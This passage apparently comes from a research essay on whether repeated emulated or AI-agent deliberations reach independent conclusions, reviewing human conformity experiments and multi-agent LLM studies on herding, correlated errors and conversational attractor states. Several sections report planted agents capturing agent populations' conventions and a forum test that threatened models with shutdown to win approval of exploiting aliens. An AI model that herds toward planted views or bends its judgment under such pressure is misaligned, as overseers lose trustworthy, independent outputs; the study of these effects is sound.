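Jacobs and Campbell (1961) studied what happens to a planted norm after the people who planted it leave. They started with small groups made up mostly of confederates, who reported that the light moved much further than people normally estimate. The few genuine participants went along. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates one at a time with new genuine participants, and later replaced those participants too, so each generation learned from the one before. The exaggeration outlasted the final confederate by several replacements, but it gradually shrank until the estimates were back to normal.

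Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary belief, because newcomers kept shifting it toward a more natural one. They inferred that lasting traditions must have some value to the people who hold them. In a similar later experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, groups passed on an effective strategy for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one.

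This resembles the pull towards a resting point in the drift model. If each replacement removed a third of the remaining exaggeration, about 13% of the planted amount would be left after five replacements and less than 2% after ten. A captured deliberation might recover similarly, but only if it has something like newcomers. The same twelve emulated people, who have all heard the archivist's version, could stay together for a thousand years. Organisers could replace one member every fifty years with a copy saved on the first day. The copies would bring back a fresh view of insects, though they might also undo some of what the group had honestly learned.

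The estimates returned to normal, but the normal estimate is also wrong, because the light does not move. Replacing members removed the bias the confederates had introduced but did not correct the illusion that everyone shared.

### Eight music markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined musical taste, which is closer to ordinary life than estimates of a moving light. On a website, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads.

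The eight worlds produced different hits. A song's share of the downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in every world than in that group. A second experiment strengthened the influence by listing the songs in order of popularity, and both effects grew.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs by this measure never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result could occur.

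As people paid more attention to each other, the winning songs won by larger margins, but it became harder to predict which songs would win in another world. Someone with only one run could therefore mistake a large margin for a repeatable result. Similarly, a group of emulated people who agree almost unanimously about insects may have reached a conclusion that few other groups would reach.

### Whether early accidents wear off

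The music worlds might have become more alike if the experiment had continued. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) divided the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the ranking from people who chose independently. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and a sample of independent choices of similar size would have scored 0.79. In the second, where the list favoured popular songs, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices.

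An early lead lasts only if newcomers choose the leading option at least as often as its current share. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first few people happen to choose it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. Its share then falls, so later people feel less pressure to choose it, and eventually the other option takes the lead.

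Van de Rijt tested this in an experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, pieces of music and election candidates. He invented earlier votes that gave the less popular option in each of seven pairs a lead of about 93%. All seven of these options lost their majority. Salganik and Watts had found something similar in an earlier experiment with songs. They reversed the popularity chart partway through, and whenever this put the worse song of a pair ahead, the better one gained on it.

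But van de Rijt also ran a version in which each person saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer registered that choice automatically. The planted option now kept its majority in two of the seven pairs.

This suggests that an archivist who only tells everyone that most people agree with her will probably lose her advantage over time, while one who controls what they can read may keep it. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) adds another condition. It reports that groups can lock in on the worse of two options when a slight majority's influence is greater than the difference in quality between them. A group would therefore be more likely to settle on the worse of two views about insects if the views seemed almost equally plausible than if one were good and the other obviously bad.

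"Quality" in these experiments means only what people would choose without influence. Self-correction takes a group back to that choice, whether or not it is wise. If most people would dismiss insects without much thought, a hundred groups might correct themselves until they all did the same.

### Ten people who decide which side a party takes

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) found that chance early differences in political opinion persisted, in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They ran two experiments with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, they randomly divided the participants among ten separate groups, or "worlds", and asked for their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had so far been more likely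 to agree with each statement, while those in the other two could not.

In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the two worlds without this information. They divided clearly in the other eight, but the direction of the divide often changed from one world to another. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in at least one world and less favourable in at least one other. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance of such a reversal on a given issue was 49%, so one world's outcome predicted another's no better than a coin toss.

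The first ten of the roughly 230 people in each world had a lot to do with this. The difference between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the difference among everyone who followed. The results from the worlds without influence were less predictive, with a correlation of 0.18 in the main analysis (the paper later gives 0.43).

People inside one of these worlds could easily have mistaken chance party alignments for matters of principle. In one world, Republicans favoured statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while Democrats favoured robot lawyers and licensed jurors. A clever commentator could surely have explained why each party's views belonged together, but would have had to explain a different set of views in another world.

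In the second experiment, before stating their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. Macy and colleagues expected these tasks to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but they weakened it, probably because they made people think about the statement itself. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, and the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. Emulated people might therefore drift less if they have to consider the reasons for a view before voting on it, although the first ten answers still mattered in this experiment.

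Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, so their results probably apply more to new questions than to old ones. Emulated groups might agree that slavery is wrong however the discussion begins, but split over a concept that none of them had heard of before year 300.

Early movers could also create false agreement among the runs. Suppose the organisers, wanting to be fair, start every run with the same ten opening speeches. If the speeches have as much effect as the first ten participants did here, the runs may agree because of them. Drawing the speeches separately for each run would produce more disagreement, but would also show how much the opening mattered.

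### Naming shapes in small and large groups

A group's size can determine whether it reaches the same answer as other groups. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, asked groups to invent names for abstract shapes. The 1,500 shapes formed a series in which each differed slightly from the last, with no natural boundaries between kinds. In each round, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. One member typed a name of up to six characters for one of the shapes, and the other had to guess which shape it was. Both earned ten cents if the guess was right.

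The 1,480 participants played for an hour, in 80 pairs and in 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. To compare two groups, Guilbeault and colleagues divided the number of successful names that both groups used by the number that at least one group used. For example, two groups with three successful names each, two of them shared, would score 2/4, or 50%. The average score was 6% between separate pairs and 50% between separate groups of 50.

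Participants came up with nearly 5,000 names, but a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently. A rare name can catch on in a pair because only one other person has to accept it. In a group of 50, someone who thinks of a rare name will hardly ever meet another person who has thought of it, while "crab" keeps coming up until it spreads to everyone. The common names often failed when someone tried them in a pair, so they did not win in large groups just because they suited the shapes.

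The large groups agreed, then, because they amplified what many people think of first. Agreement of this kind is poor evidence that an answer is correct, and here there was no correct answer. If most people's first thought is that insects are too simple to suffer, large isolated groups might converge on that view more reliably than small ones. Organisers should therefore be careful when comparing agreement between groups of different sizes, because moving from twelve people to fifty could make the runs agree more without improving anyone's reasoning.

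Guilbeault and colleagues also planted confederates in six more groups of 24. The confederates made up 37% of each group (about nine people) and promoted rare names, such as "sumo" for shapes that other groups called "crab". All six groups adopted the confederates' names. The vocabularies of these groups overlapped by 58%, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of the same size.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of an archivist who reaches every run. The manipulated groups agreed more than the honest ones, so anyone who trusted the groups in proportion to their agreement would have trusted the manipulated ones most. The full records would have revealed more than the level of agreement did, because "crab" came up in all six groups and lost each time to a name that the same minority kept repeating.

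The planted names succeeded where van de Rijt's planted votes failed, probably because a name is more useful when other people use it, while a song is no better to listen to because others have downloaded it. The confederates stayed for the whole game, which may also have helped. Definitions and procedures are the parts of an emulated deliberation most like names. A faction might find it hard to keep everyone believing that insects do not matter, but easier to establish a definition of "suffering" that excludes them. Later arguments would then use that definition.

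### Like-minded groups and briefed groups

The members of these groups called out numbers, downloaded songs or typed names, but they didn't really discuss anything. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

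The groups from the two cities moved apart because they started with different people and discussion exaggerated the difference. An organiser who had recruited only in Boulder would have seen separate groups move in the same direction without any contact, and might have taken this as several independent confirmations of the liberal view. An organiser in Colorado Springs could have made the same mistake about the conservative view. If emulated people are all volunteers for emulation, they could similarly share an outlook that discussion strengthens in every run.

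Discussion does not always have this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberations in which participants receive briefing materials on each issue. Sunstein (2000) observed that Fishkin's groups do not systematically become more extreme, and attributed this to the setting, including the claims of fact and value in the materials. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one of these deliberations, in which the share of Republicans who supported forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had worried about taxes and crime, and learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

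Good materials can thus stop separate groups from drifting in the direction they already leaned. But every group receives the same materials, so the groups may converge on a better-informed view or on the view of someone who slanted the materials. As with the wording of the question, organisers could vary the materials and use each version in several runs.

The organisers could also look for exaggeration within each run. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish homogenization, in which opinions within a group become less varied, from polarization, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer extreme. Measuring either requires only the members' opinions before and after deliberation. If groups that start slightly in favour of insects nearly all end strongly in favour, and groups that start slightly against end strongly against, the runs are magnifying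 their starting opinions, and the organisers could learn almost as much from a survey on the first day.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached conflicting results, even though they were experts working on a factual question.

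Nobody had manipulated them, and they had good reasons to be accurate. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* concludes from this kind of evidence that agreement between researchers may remain low regardless of their expertise in methods. The same review describes 70 teams who tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain images. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and these choices affected their conclusions. Each choice may be reasonable, like the decision to put off insects until the easier cases were finished, but a long analysis contains many of them.

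Some of the disagreement may come from the question the teams were given. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data included two measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies, covering areas such as jobs, healthcare, pensions and housing. That makes twelve possible combinations before anyone chooses a statistical method. If one team finds that immigration reduces support for housing policies and another finds that it does not reduce support for pensions, their findings do not contradict each other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

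Both points apply to emulated deliberation. "How much do insects count?" could be a question about how intensely they suffer, how bad a given amount of suffering is, or what people should give up to prevent it. Groups that seem to disagree may have answered different questions. The organisers could ask about each of these separately, but that might build in assumptions the groups would have rejected. If they left the question vague, they would face the situation Breznau and Rinke describe, because each group would have to interpret it.

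### Programs that failed together

Software provides a better test of shared error because engineers can check a program's output. When they need very reliable software, they sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and accept the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978. If one of three versions makes a mistake, the other two should outvote it. The method closely resembles comparing isolated deliberations, and both depend on the separate teams or groups not making mistakes together.

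Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of a program written independently from the same specification at two universities, and then ran a million tests. The programs were individually extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than if their failures had been independent.

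Some inputs are probably harder to handle than others, which would make programs fail together even if their programmers never met or copied anything. Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that each program fails on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If two programs failed independently across all inputs, they would fail together on one input in a million. If they fail independently only within the tricky inputs, they fail together on 1% of those, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times as often.

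Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson said in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. They concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and include dependent errors when they calculate its reliability. Voting can still catch many mistakes, although the effective number of versions is lower than the number of teams. Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong outputs, which would alert someone to the failure.

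It is also hard to prove that shared failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that when software has to be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently, because the failures would be so infrequent that nobody could test for long enough to see them. Organisers of parallel deliberations would meet this problem at much lower levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that an influence captures every run in fewer than one set out of a thousand, they would need to check about 3,000 sets and find no such case. Each set might contain a hundred runs of a thousand years, and somebody would have to know the right answers to check them.

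### When separate groups differ and when they err together

Isolation produced opposite results in these experiments. The music and political worlds diverged without anyone manipulating them, while the programmers' programs failed on the same inputs even though the programmers worked separately.

The results seem to differ because the errors had different sources. In the music and political worlds, people responded to what others in their own world had done, so each world amplified its own chance events. Isolation kept the effects from spreading, and differences between the worlds made them visible. The programming errors came at least partly from the task itself, which was the same for everyone, so isolating the programmers could not remove the difficulty.

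An emulated deliberation would have both features. Its members would influence one another for centuries, and all the groups would face the same hard question with the same kind of mind. The results might resemble those of Sherif's groups, which gave different estimates of how far the light had moved but all wrongly agreed that it had moved. Organisers who focus on the disagreement may overlook assumptions that all the groups share, such as that insects feel pain.

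### From an hour to a thousand years

The experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of more time. The music worlds moved closer to independent choices as more people took part. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found that the political worlds had not moved closer together. Pairs who played the naming game for longer became more firmly attached to their different names.

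Macy and colleagues think their results differed from those in the music worlds because of how they displayed earlier answers. Every download of an unpopular song raised its count, so the next person was slightly more likely to notice it. In the political worlds, people saw only which party was ahead, so someone who went against the trend usually changed nothing on the screen. Reversing the lead would have taken several such people in a row.

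Visible dissent can greatly reduce conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, which van de Rijt also examined, people matched lines by length after hearing others give an answer that was plainly wrong. They gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had done so, but only 9% of the time when one person had answered correctly. It is therefore important for emulated groups to keep records of dissent. If a group's summary in year 400 reads only "the group holds that insects do not count", it works like the party colours on Macy's screen. If it also records that three of the twelve members disagreed, and why, later members who have doubts can start from those reasons.

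Other differences might keep these results from applying to emulated people. Most participants in the music and political experiments answered once and left, and each world changed as new people arrived. Emulated people would stay, and could reconsider what they said a century earlier. They might also have read about Sherif and be on their guard, although most of his participants did not think the group had influenced them. They would care about the answer much more than a volunteer cares about the name of a shape. That could make them more careful, or more reluctant to admit a mistake after defending it for 200 years.

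Skill and effort probably would not prevent all of these problems. Breznau's teams of trained researchers still reached conflicting results, and Knight and Leveson's programs shared failures despite being very reliable. These two studies are the closest to serious intellectual work, and they make it hard to dismiss the other results as carelessness by people with nothing at stake. But we cannot use them to estimate how often groups of emulated people would drift, or how often all of them would make the same mistake. Even within an hour, the rates depended on the task. Macy and colleagues lowered the correlation with the first ten people from 0.67 to 0.42 by adding two short questions, and a thousand-year deliberation would include many changes of that size.

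## Experiments with repeated runs of AI models

Repeated runs of language models are the closest working equivalent of parallel emulated deliberations. A language model is a program that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers can restart a discussion between models from the same point as often as they like and change one thing each time, which they cannot do with Breznau's 73 teams. Language models also produce arguments about open questions in ordinary language, unlike bacteria and simple models of drift.

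AI agents are still a poor substitute for people. A "population" of agents is usually one model run many times, each time with a different description of the speaker and of events so far. Developers have trained most of these models to behave as helpful assistants, so the agents share many habits. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how trust builds up in a community, reports that agents' responses varied only a twentieth as much as those of real populations. Twelve different emulated people should vary more than that. The community Christiano imagined, in which one person might copy themselves, would be closer to these experiments.

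### Identical reruns and reworded questions

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, set up committees of five agents that discussed a policy problem for 20 rounds and chose among three options. On a computer configured to remove all randomness, rerunning a committee reproduced the whole discussion exactly. A hundred such reruns would agree perfectly but provide no more evidence than one. An emulator is also a program, so organisers would have to check that different random seeds produced different discussions.

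The committees then received 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings, and nine versions that differed only in formatting. The facts, numbers and options stayed the same, but the discussions still diverged over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. The wording often mattered less when the agents judged once without discussion, so the discussion seems to have magnified small differences.

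The committee's design affected how quickly the runs separated. In one scenario, Shimao and colleagues repeated the discussion on commercial systems without deliberately changing anything. According to their fitted growth rates, the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles, and about fivefold when the committee mixed models. Letting agents see three earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the separation in all four scenarios where they tried it.

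This supports Marcello's worry that accidents can affect conclusions. But a committee may easily switch between two options that are about equally good, and the experiment did not measure whether the changed decisions were worse.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game much like the one Guilbeault's participants played with shapes. In each round, two of 24 agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the population settled on a single letter without central control.

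They repeated the game up to 40 times per model. Some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. Some agents had preferred certain letters from the beginning, but a bias also appeared in groups whose members had no initial preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, an agent using the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, which is consistent with no preference. By its third turn, this had risen to 56.3%.

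The agents responded unequally to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many rounds, this made M more likely to win.

Testing every emulated person for bias on the first day, and beginning only with those who pass, would miss a bias of this kind, because it comes from how people respond to a series of agreements and disagreements. Comparing the runs would not reveal it either, because it would affect every run.

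Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the letter the rest had rejected. The share of planted agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter they promoted. One model's populations abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents. An archivist would similarly find it easiest to push a group toward a conclusion it already tended to reach. Her influence would also be hardest to detect in that case, because her run would reach the same conclusion as the honest ones.

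*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when agents converge on a norm, it can be unclear whether the norm came from their interaction or from their training data. Agents are unlikely to have learned a preference for M over Q from books. But if a hundred groups of agents all adopted a rule against lying, they could be repeating what they had read.

### Parallel worlds of agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 13 models. Each agent chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend. Each model had one world in which 1,440 agents chose independently, and 16 worlds in which 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

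When the agents chose independently, random halves of a population produced almost the same ranking, but when they could see the counts, separate worlds produced different hits. The agents' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had in the original experiment when the songs were in random order, and about four times as far when the most popular songs were listed first. The human worlds had mostly corrected themselves over time, but under this stronger influence the agents' worlds did not improve on average.

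Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less, but this did not reliably make their worlds self-correct. The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics. Even so, an organiser could get near-perfect agreement or wide disagreement from the same model and songs just by deciding whether the agents saw each other's choices.

Other features of a group may repeat more reliably. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents with fixed personas, growing memories and no task into a small social network with a public feed, private messages and group chats. They ran the simulation ten times from the same start, for about 70 simulated hours each time, and found that 32 of 37 measurements were stable. In every run, the agents first talked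 widely and then kept up contact with only a few partners. Some of the same pairs formed again more often than chance would predict.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a 2025 review, is more pessimistic and argues that small fluctuations in conversation prevent researchers from reproducing a population's overall course. The review and the findings of Alisch and colleagues can both be right if the general pattern of contacts is stable while the content of the conversations is not. Alisch and colleagues measured who talked to whom and how, rather than whether the agents reached the same opinions. The recurring pairs also exceeded the stricter chance baseline only in their main set-up.

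### Drift with company and alone

Agents can also change in ways unrelated to the topic they are discussing. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss for 30 rounds how to divide a budget. The copies differed only in a short private briefing. Before and after the discussion, each copy took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets.

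Copies that held a discussion shifted their answers by about 0.18 points more per personality trait than copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion. The researchers conclude that a group whose members have interacted counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. This matches the earlier rule that each run counts as one voter.

But another set of copies wrote private notes for 30 rounds without partners and showed about three-quarters of the same extra shift. The remaining difference could easily have been chance. Most of this drift may come from producing and rereading a lot of text. Isolating emulated people from bad company might not protect them if long periods of thought change them anyway, as Armstrong feared. Organisers could measure this by giving some participants the same question and the same time to think, but nobody to talk to.

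### Different models with the same mistakes

Separately developed language models often make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

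Some of this agreement is probably due to questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Organisers who obtained emulators from two suppliers could likewise be using two nearly identical ones without knowing it.

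*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that acted as judges. Under the earlier formula for the effective number of runs, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

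A majority vote may also discard a correct answer that one model found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the majority's score. The models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so extra votes often supported the mistake.

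Runs of one model that differ only by random chance can still converge on errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question in tests of mathematics and difficult science questions. In one comparison on the science questions, the answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

### How much a second kind of model helps

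Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. Suppose two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. The probability that both accept it is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If each model's error rate *p* is 0.2 and the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.36, both models approve 9.8% of false claims. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, so the models can differ noticeably more and still approve nearly as many false claims together. Halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

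The measurements from 15 models were similar. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading judgments from the models' internal activity, and shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, it was slightly higher for the mixed pairs. Organisers might therefore get more protection against ordinary mistakes by improving one emulator than by adding a second of similar quality, but they would still need a second to guard against a fault in the first.

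Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Organisers could ask some copies of a group whether an insect's pain matters more than a fish's, and other copies whether it matters no more than a fish's. If the copies said yes to both questions, their answers would be contradictory in the same way. The method would not detect runs that consistently gave the wrong answer.

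### Similar answers to open questions

Different models also tend to give similar answers when a question has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a program that turns text into numbers to score how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses said that time is a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

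Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores exaggerated the agreement. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8, partly because they answered the same request in a similar style. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. People asked for a metaphor about time might also write mostly about rivers, but there were no matching human responses to check this against.

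In one sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river. The rest contained many rarer ideas, such as time as a pickpocket or a glacier, and different prompts made the responses more varied. Repeated runs may therefore reach only a few common conclusions because of how the organisers asked the question, even if the participants could have thought of others.

The disagreement over measurement also matters for Dai's plan to have simple programs count conclusions, because a shared style can look like convergence. Organisers should first test such a program on reports known to reach different conclusions.

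### Conversations that end in the same place

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two copies of the model talked freely, their conversations moved toward similar themes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the pattern: more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and very few words. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Bowman and Fish, opens with a line from one such conversation: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

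A possible explanation is that each copy answers its partner's positive tone with a slightly more positive one. If every message strengthened the tone by 5%, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 messages, whether or not the copies were right about anything.

Ko and Geiping also ran their own debates on 20 controversial topics. Two copies of the same model argued opposite sides for 20 turns, and their text moved toward a region typical of that model. The regions remained when the copies had no assigned sides, and selected debates settled in similar places with three different random seeds. Where a debate settles seems to depend more on the model than on the topic. However, the measurements covered the style and content of the text, not whether its conclusions were true.

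When two different models debated, some moved their partners toward their own positions much more than others did. Claude Haiku had a large influence, for instance, while GPT-4.1 nano changed position easily. A mixed group of emulated people might similarly end up near the views of its most influential member, even if no one was trying to capture the discussion.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models in 60-message conversations that began with "Hello!" and had no assigned task. Four models from four companies usually reached the spiritual state within the first half and stayed there. The other three, including a Claude model, mostly did not. A different Claude model, one of the four that usually reached the state, classified the conversations, although a separate measurement of the text also distinguished the two kinds.

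The conversations also changed the models' answers to surveys. Several models from different companies became more likely to say that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious, and less likely to explain the world mechanically. Nobody had given the models new evidence for these views, and related training could have pushed them all in the same direction. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they discovered a philosophy independently, though an observer who saw only the final surveys might think it did.

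The most common topic varies among later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests with 200 conversations per model, lists it as consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 46%, and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 50%. Changes in training explain this difference between generations more easily than the idea that careful thought simply leads to the topic of consciousness.

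### Repeating a moral question

In a small study of moral convergence posted on an online forum, models were asked whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour, and were told there would be no legal consequences. Each model received the question 20 times, with randomness set high. The smallest model judged the plan unjustified in ten runs, gave an ambiguous answer in eight, and reached another conclusion in two. Among the models that answered, the most consistent one judged it unjustified in 16 runs.

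The differences between models are weak evidence for the author's suggestion that more capable models might converge better, since even the gap between 10 and 16 out of 20 would arise by chance about one time in ten if both models had the same underlying tendency. A fifth model refused to answer in all 20 runs, so its runs agreed perfectly without showing any moral reasoning. When the author threatened the models with shutdown unless they approved the plan, the number of runs that judged it unjustified changed by no more than two per model. The number that reached another conclusion rose from two to five for the smallest model and from one to four for another, as ambiguous answers became rarer, but changes of this size could also be due to chance.

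The reasoning was sometimes more informative than the count. In one run, the smallest model identified the aliens' preferences and social bonds, then treated them as something the company could exploit. The reasoning in runs that rejected the plan included much the same facts. Organisers who compared only the emulated groups' factual findings about insects could miss this kind of disagreement.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared simulated discussions with human citizens' assemblies. It used 1,980 runs with five agents each, an average of 15 runs for each combination of 12 assembly topics and 11 model configurations. In each run, the agents spoke in random order for two rounds and completed surveys about their reasons and preferences before and after the discussion.

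The agents were as polite as people in discussion and justified their views as much. But their initial views were only about a third as diverse, and discussion moved them further apart, whereas people's views usually moved closer together. The agents' reasons and preferences became only slightly more consistent across the group, mainly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. Someone who selected runs for the quality of their conversation could therefore choose ones in which the agents had hardly combined their views.

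*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) suggests one reason why starting diversity matters. It models each agent as having a hidden belief that keeps pulling it back, and finds that discussions settle within the range of those beliefs. If emulated people behaved similarly, a group whose hidden beliefs all favoured humans might never reach the opposite view, however many times the organisers reran the discussion.

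Agents in a simulated deliberation may change their opinions for reasons other than discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from a real 2017 deliberative poll and tested whether the agents needed to hear each other to change position. It concludes that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views, and changing position because of other participants are separate properties, so a run can have one without the others.

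### Which changes made the runs differ

Personas had mixed effects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that telling a model it was a philosopher changed few of its survey answers, while telling it that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed many more. In Flechtner's pilot, giving agents personas did not restore the human pattern of deliberation. But replacing all the personas in Alisch's social network could produce larger cliques and more lasting partnerships.

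| What changed between runs | Where it mattered | Where it mattered less |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | Hit songs when agents saw each other's choices; verdicts about the aliens | Song rankings from independent choices; end regions of debates |
| Wording or format | Committee decisions | Verdicts about the aliens, where a threat had no clear effect |
| Personas | Some survey answers; patterns of contact | Basic beliefs about whether the world is good or safe |
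| The model | Winning letters; end states of open conversations | Many shared wrong answers |

The small changes in the first two rows are the easiest to make on a single emulator. They can create a lot of visible disagreement, but that doesn't make the runs independent. More random seeds would improve the estimate of how the groups split, but they wouldn't expose a framing that none of the groups questions.

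Organisers with only one emulator would learn more if they substantially changed the people, their training and the questions between runs. Even then, the runs might all settle into a state that came from the emulator. If every run ended in mutual gratitude and silence, the organisers would have to run the same people on a different emulator to find out whether the people or the emulator caused it.
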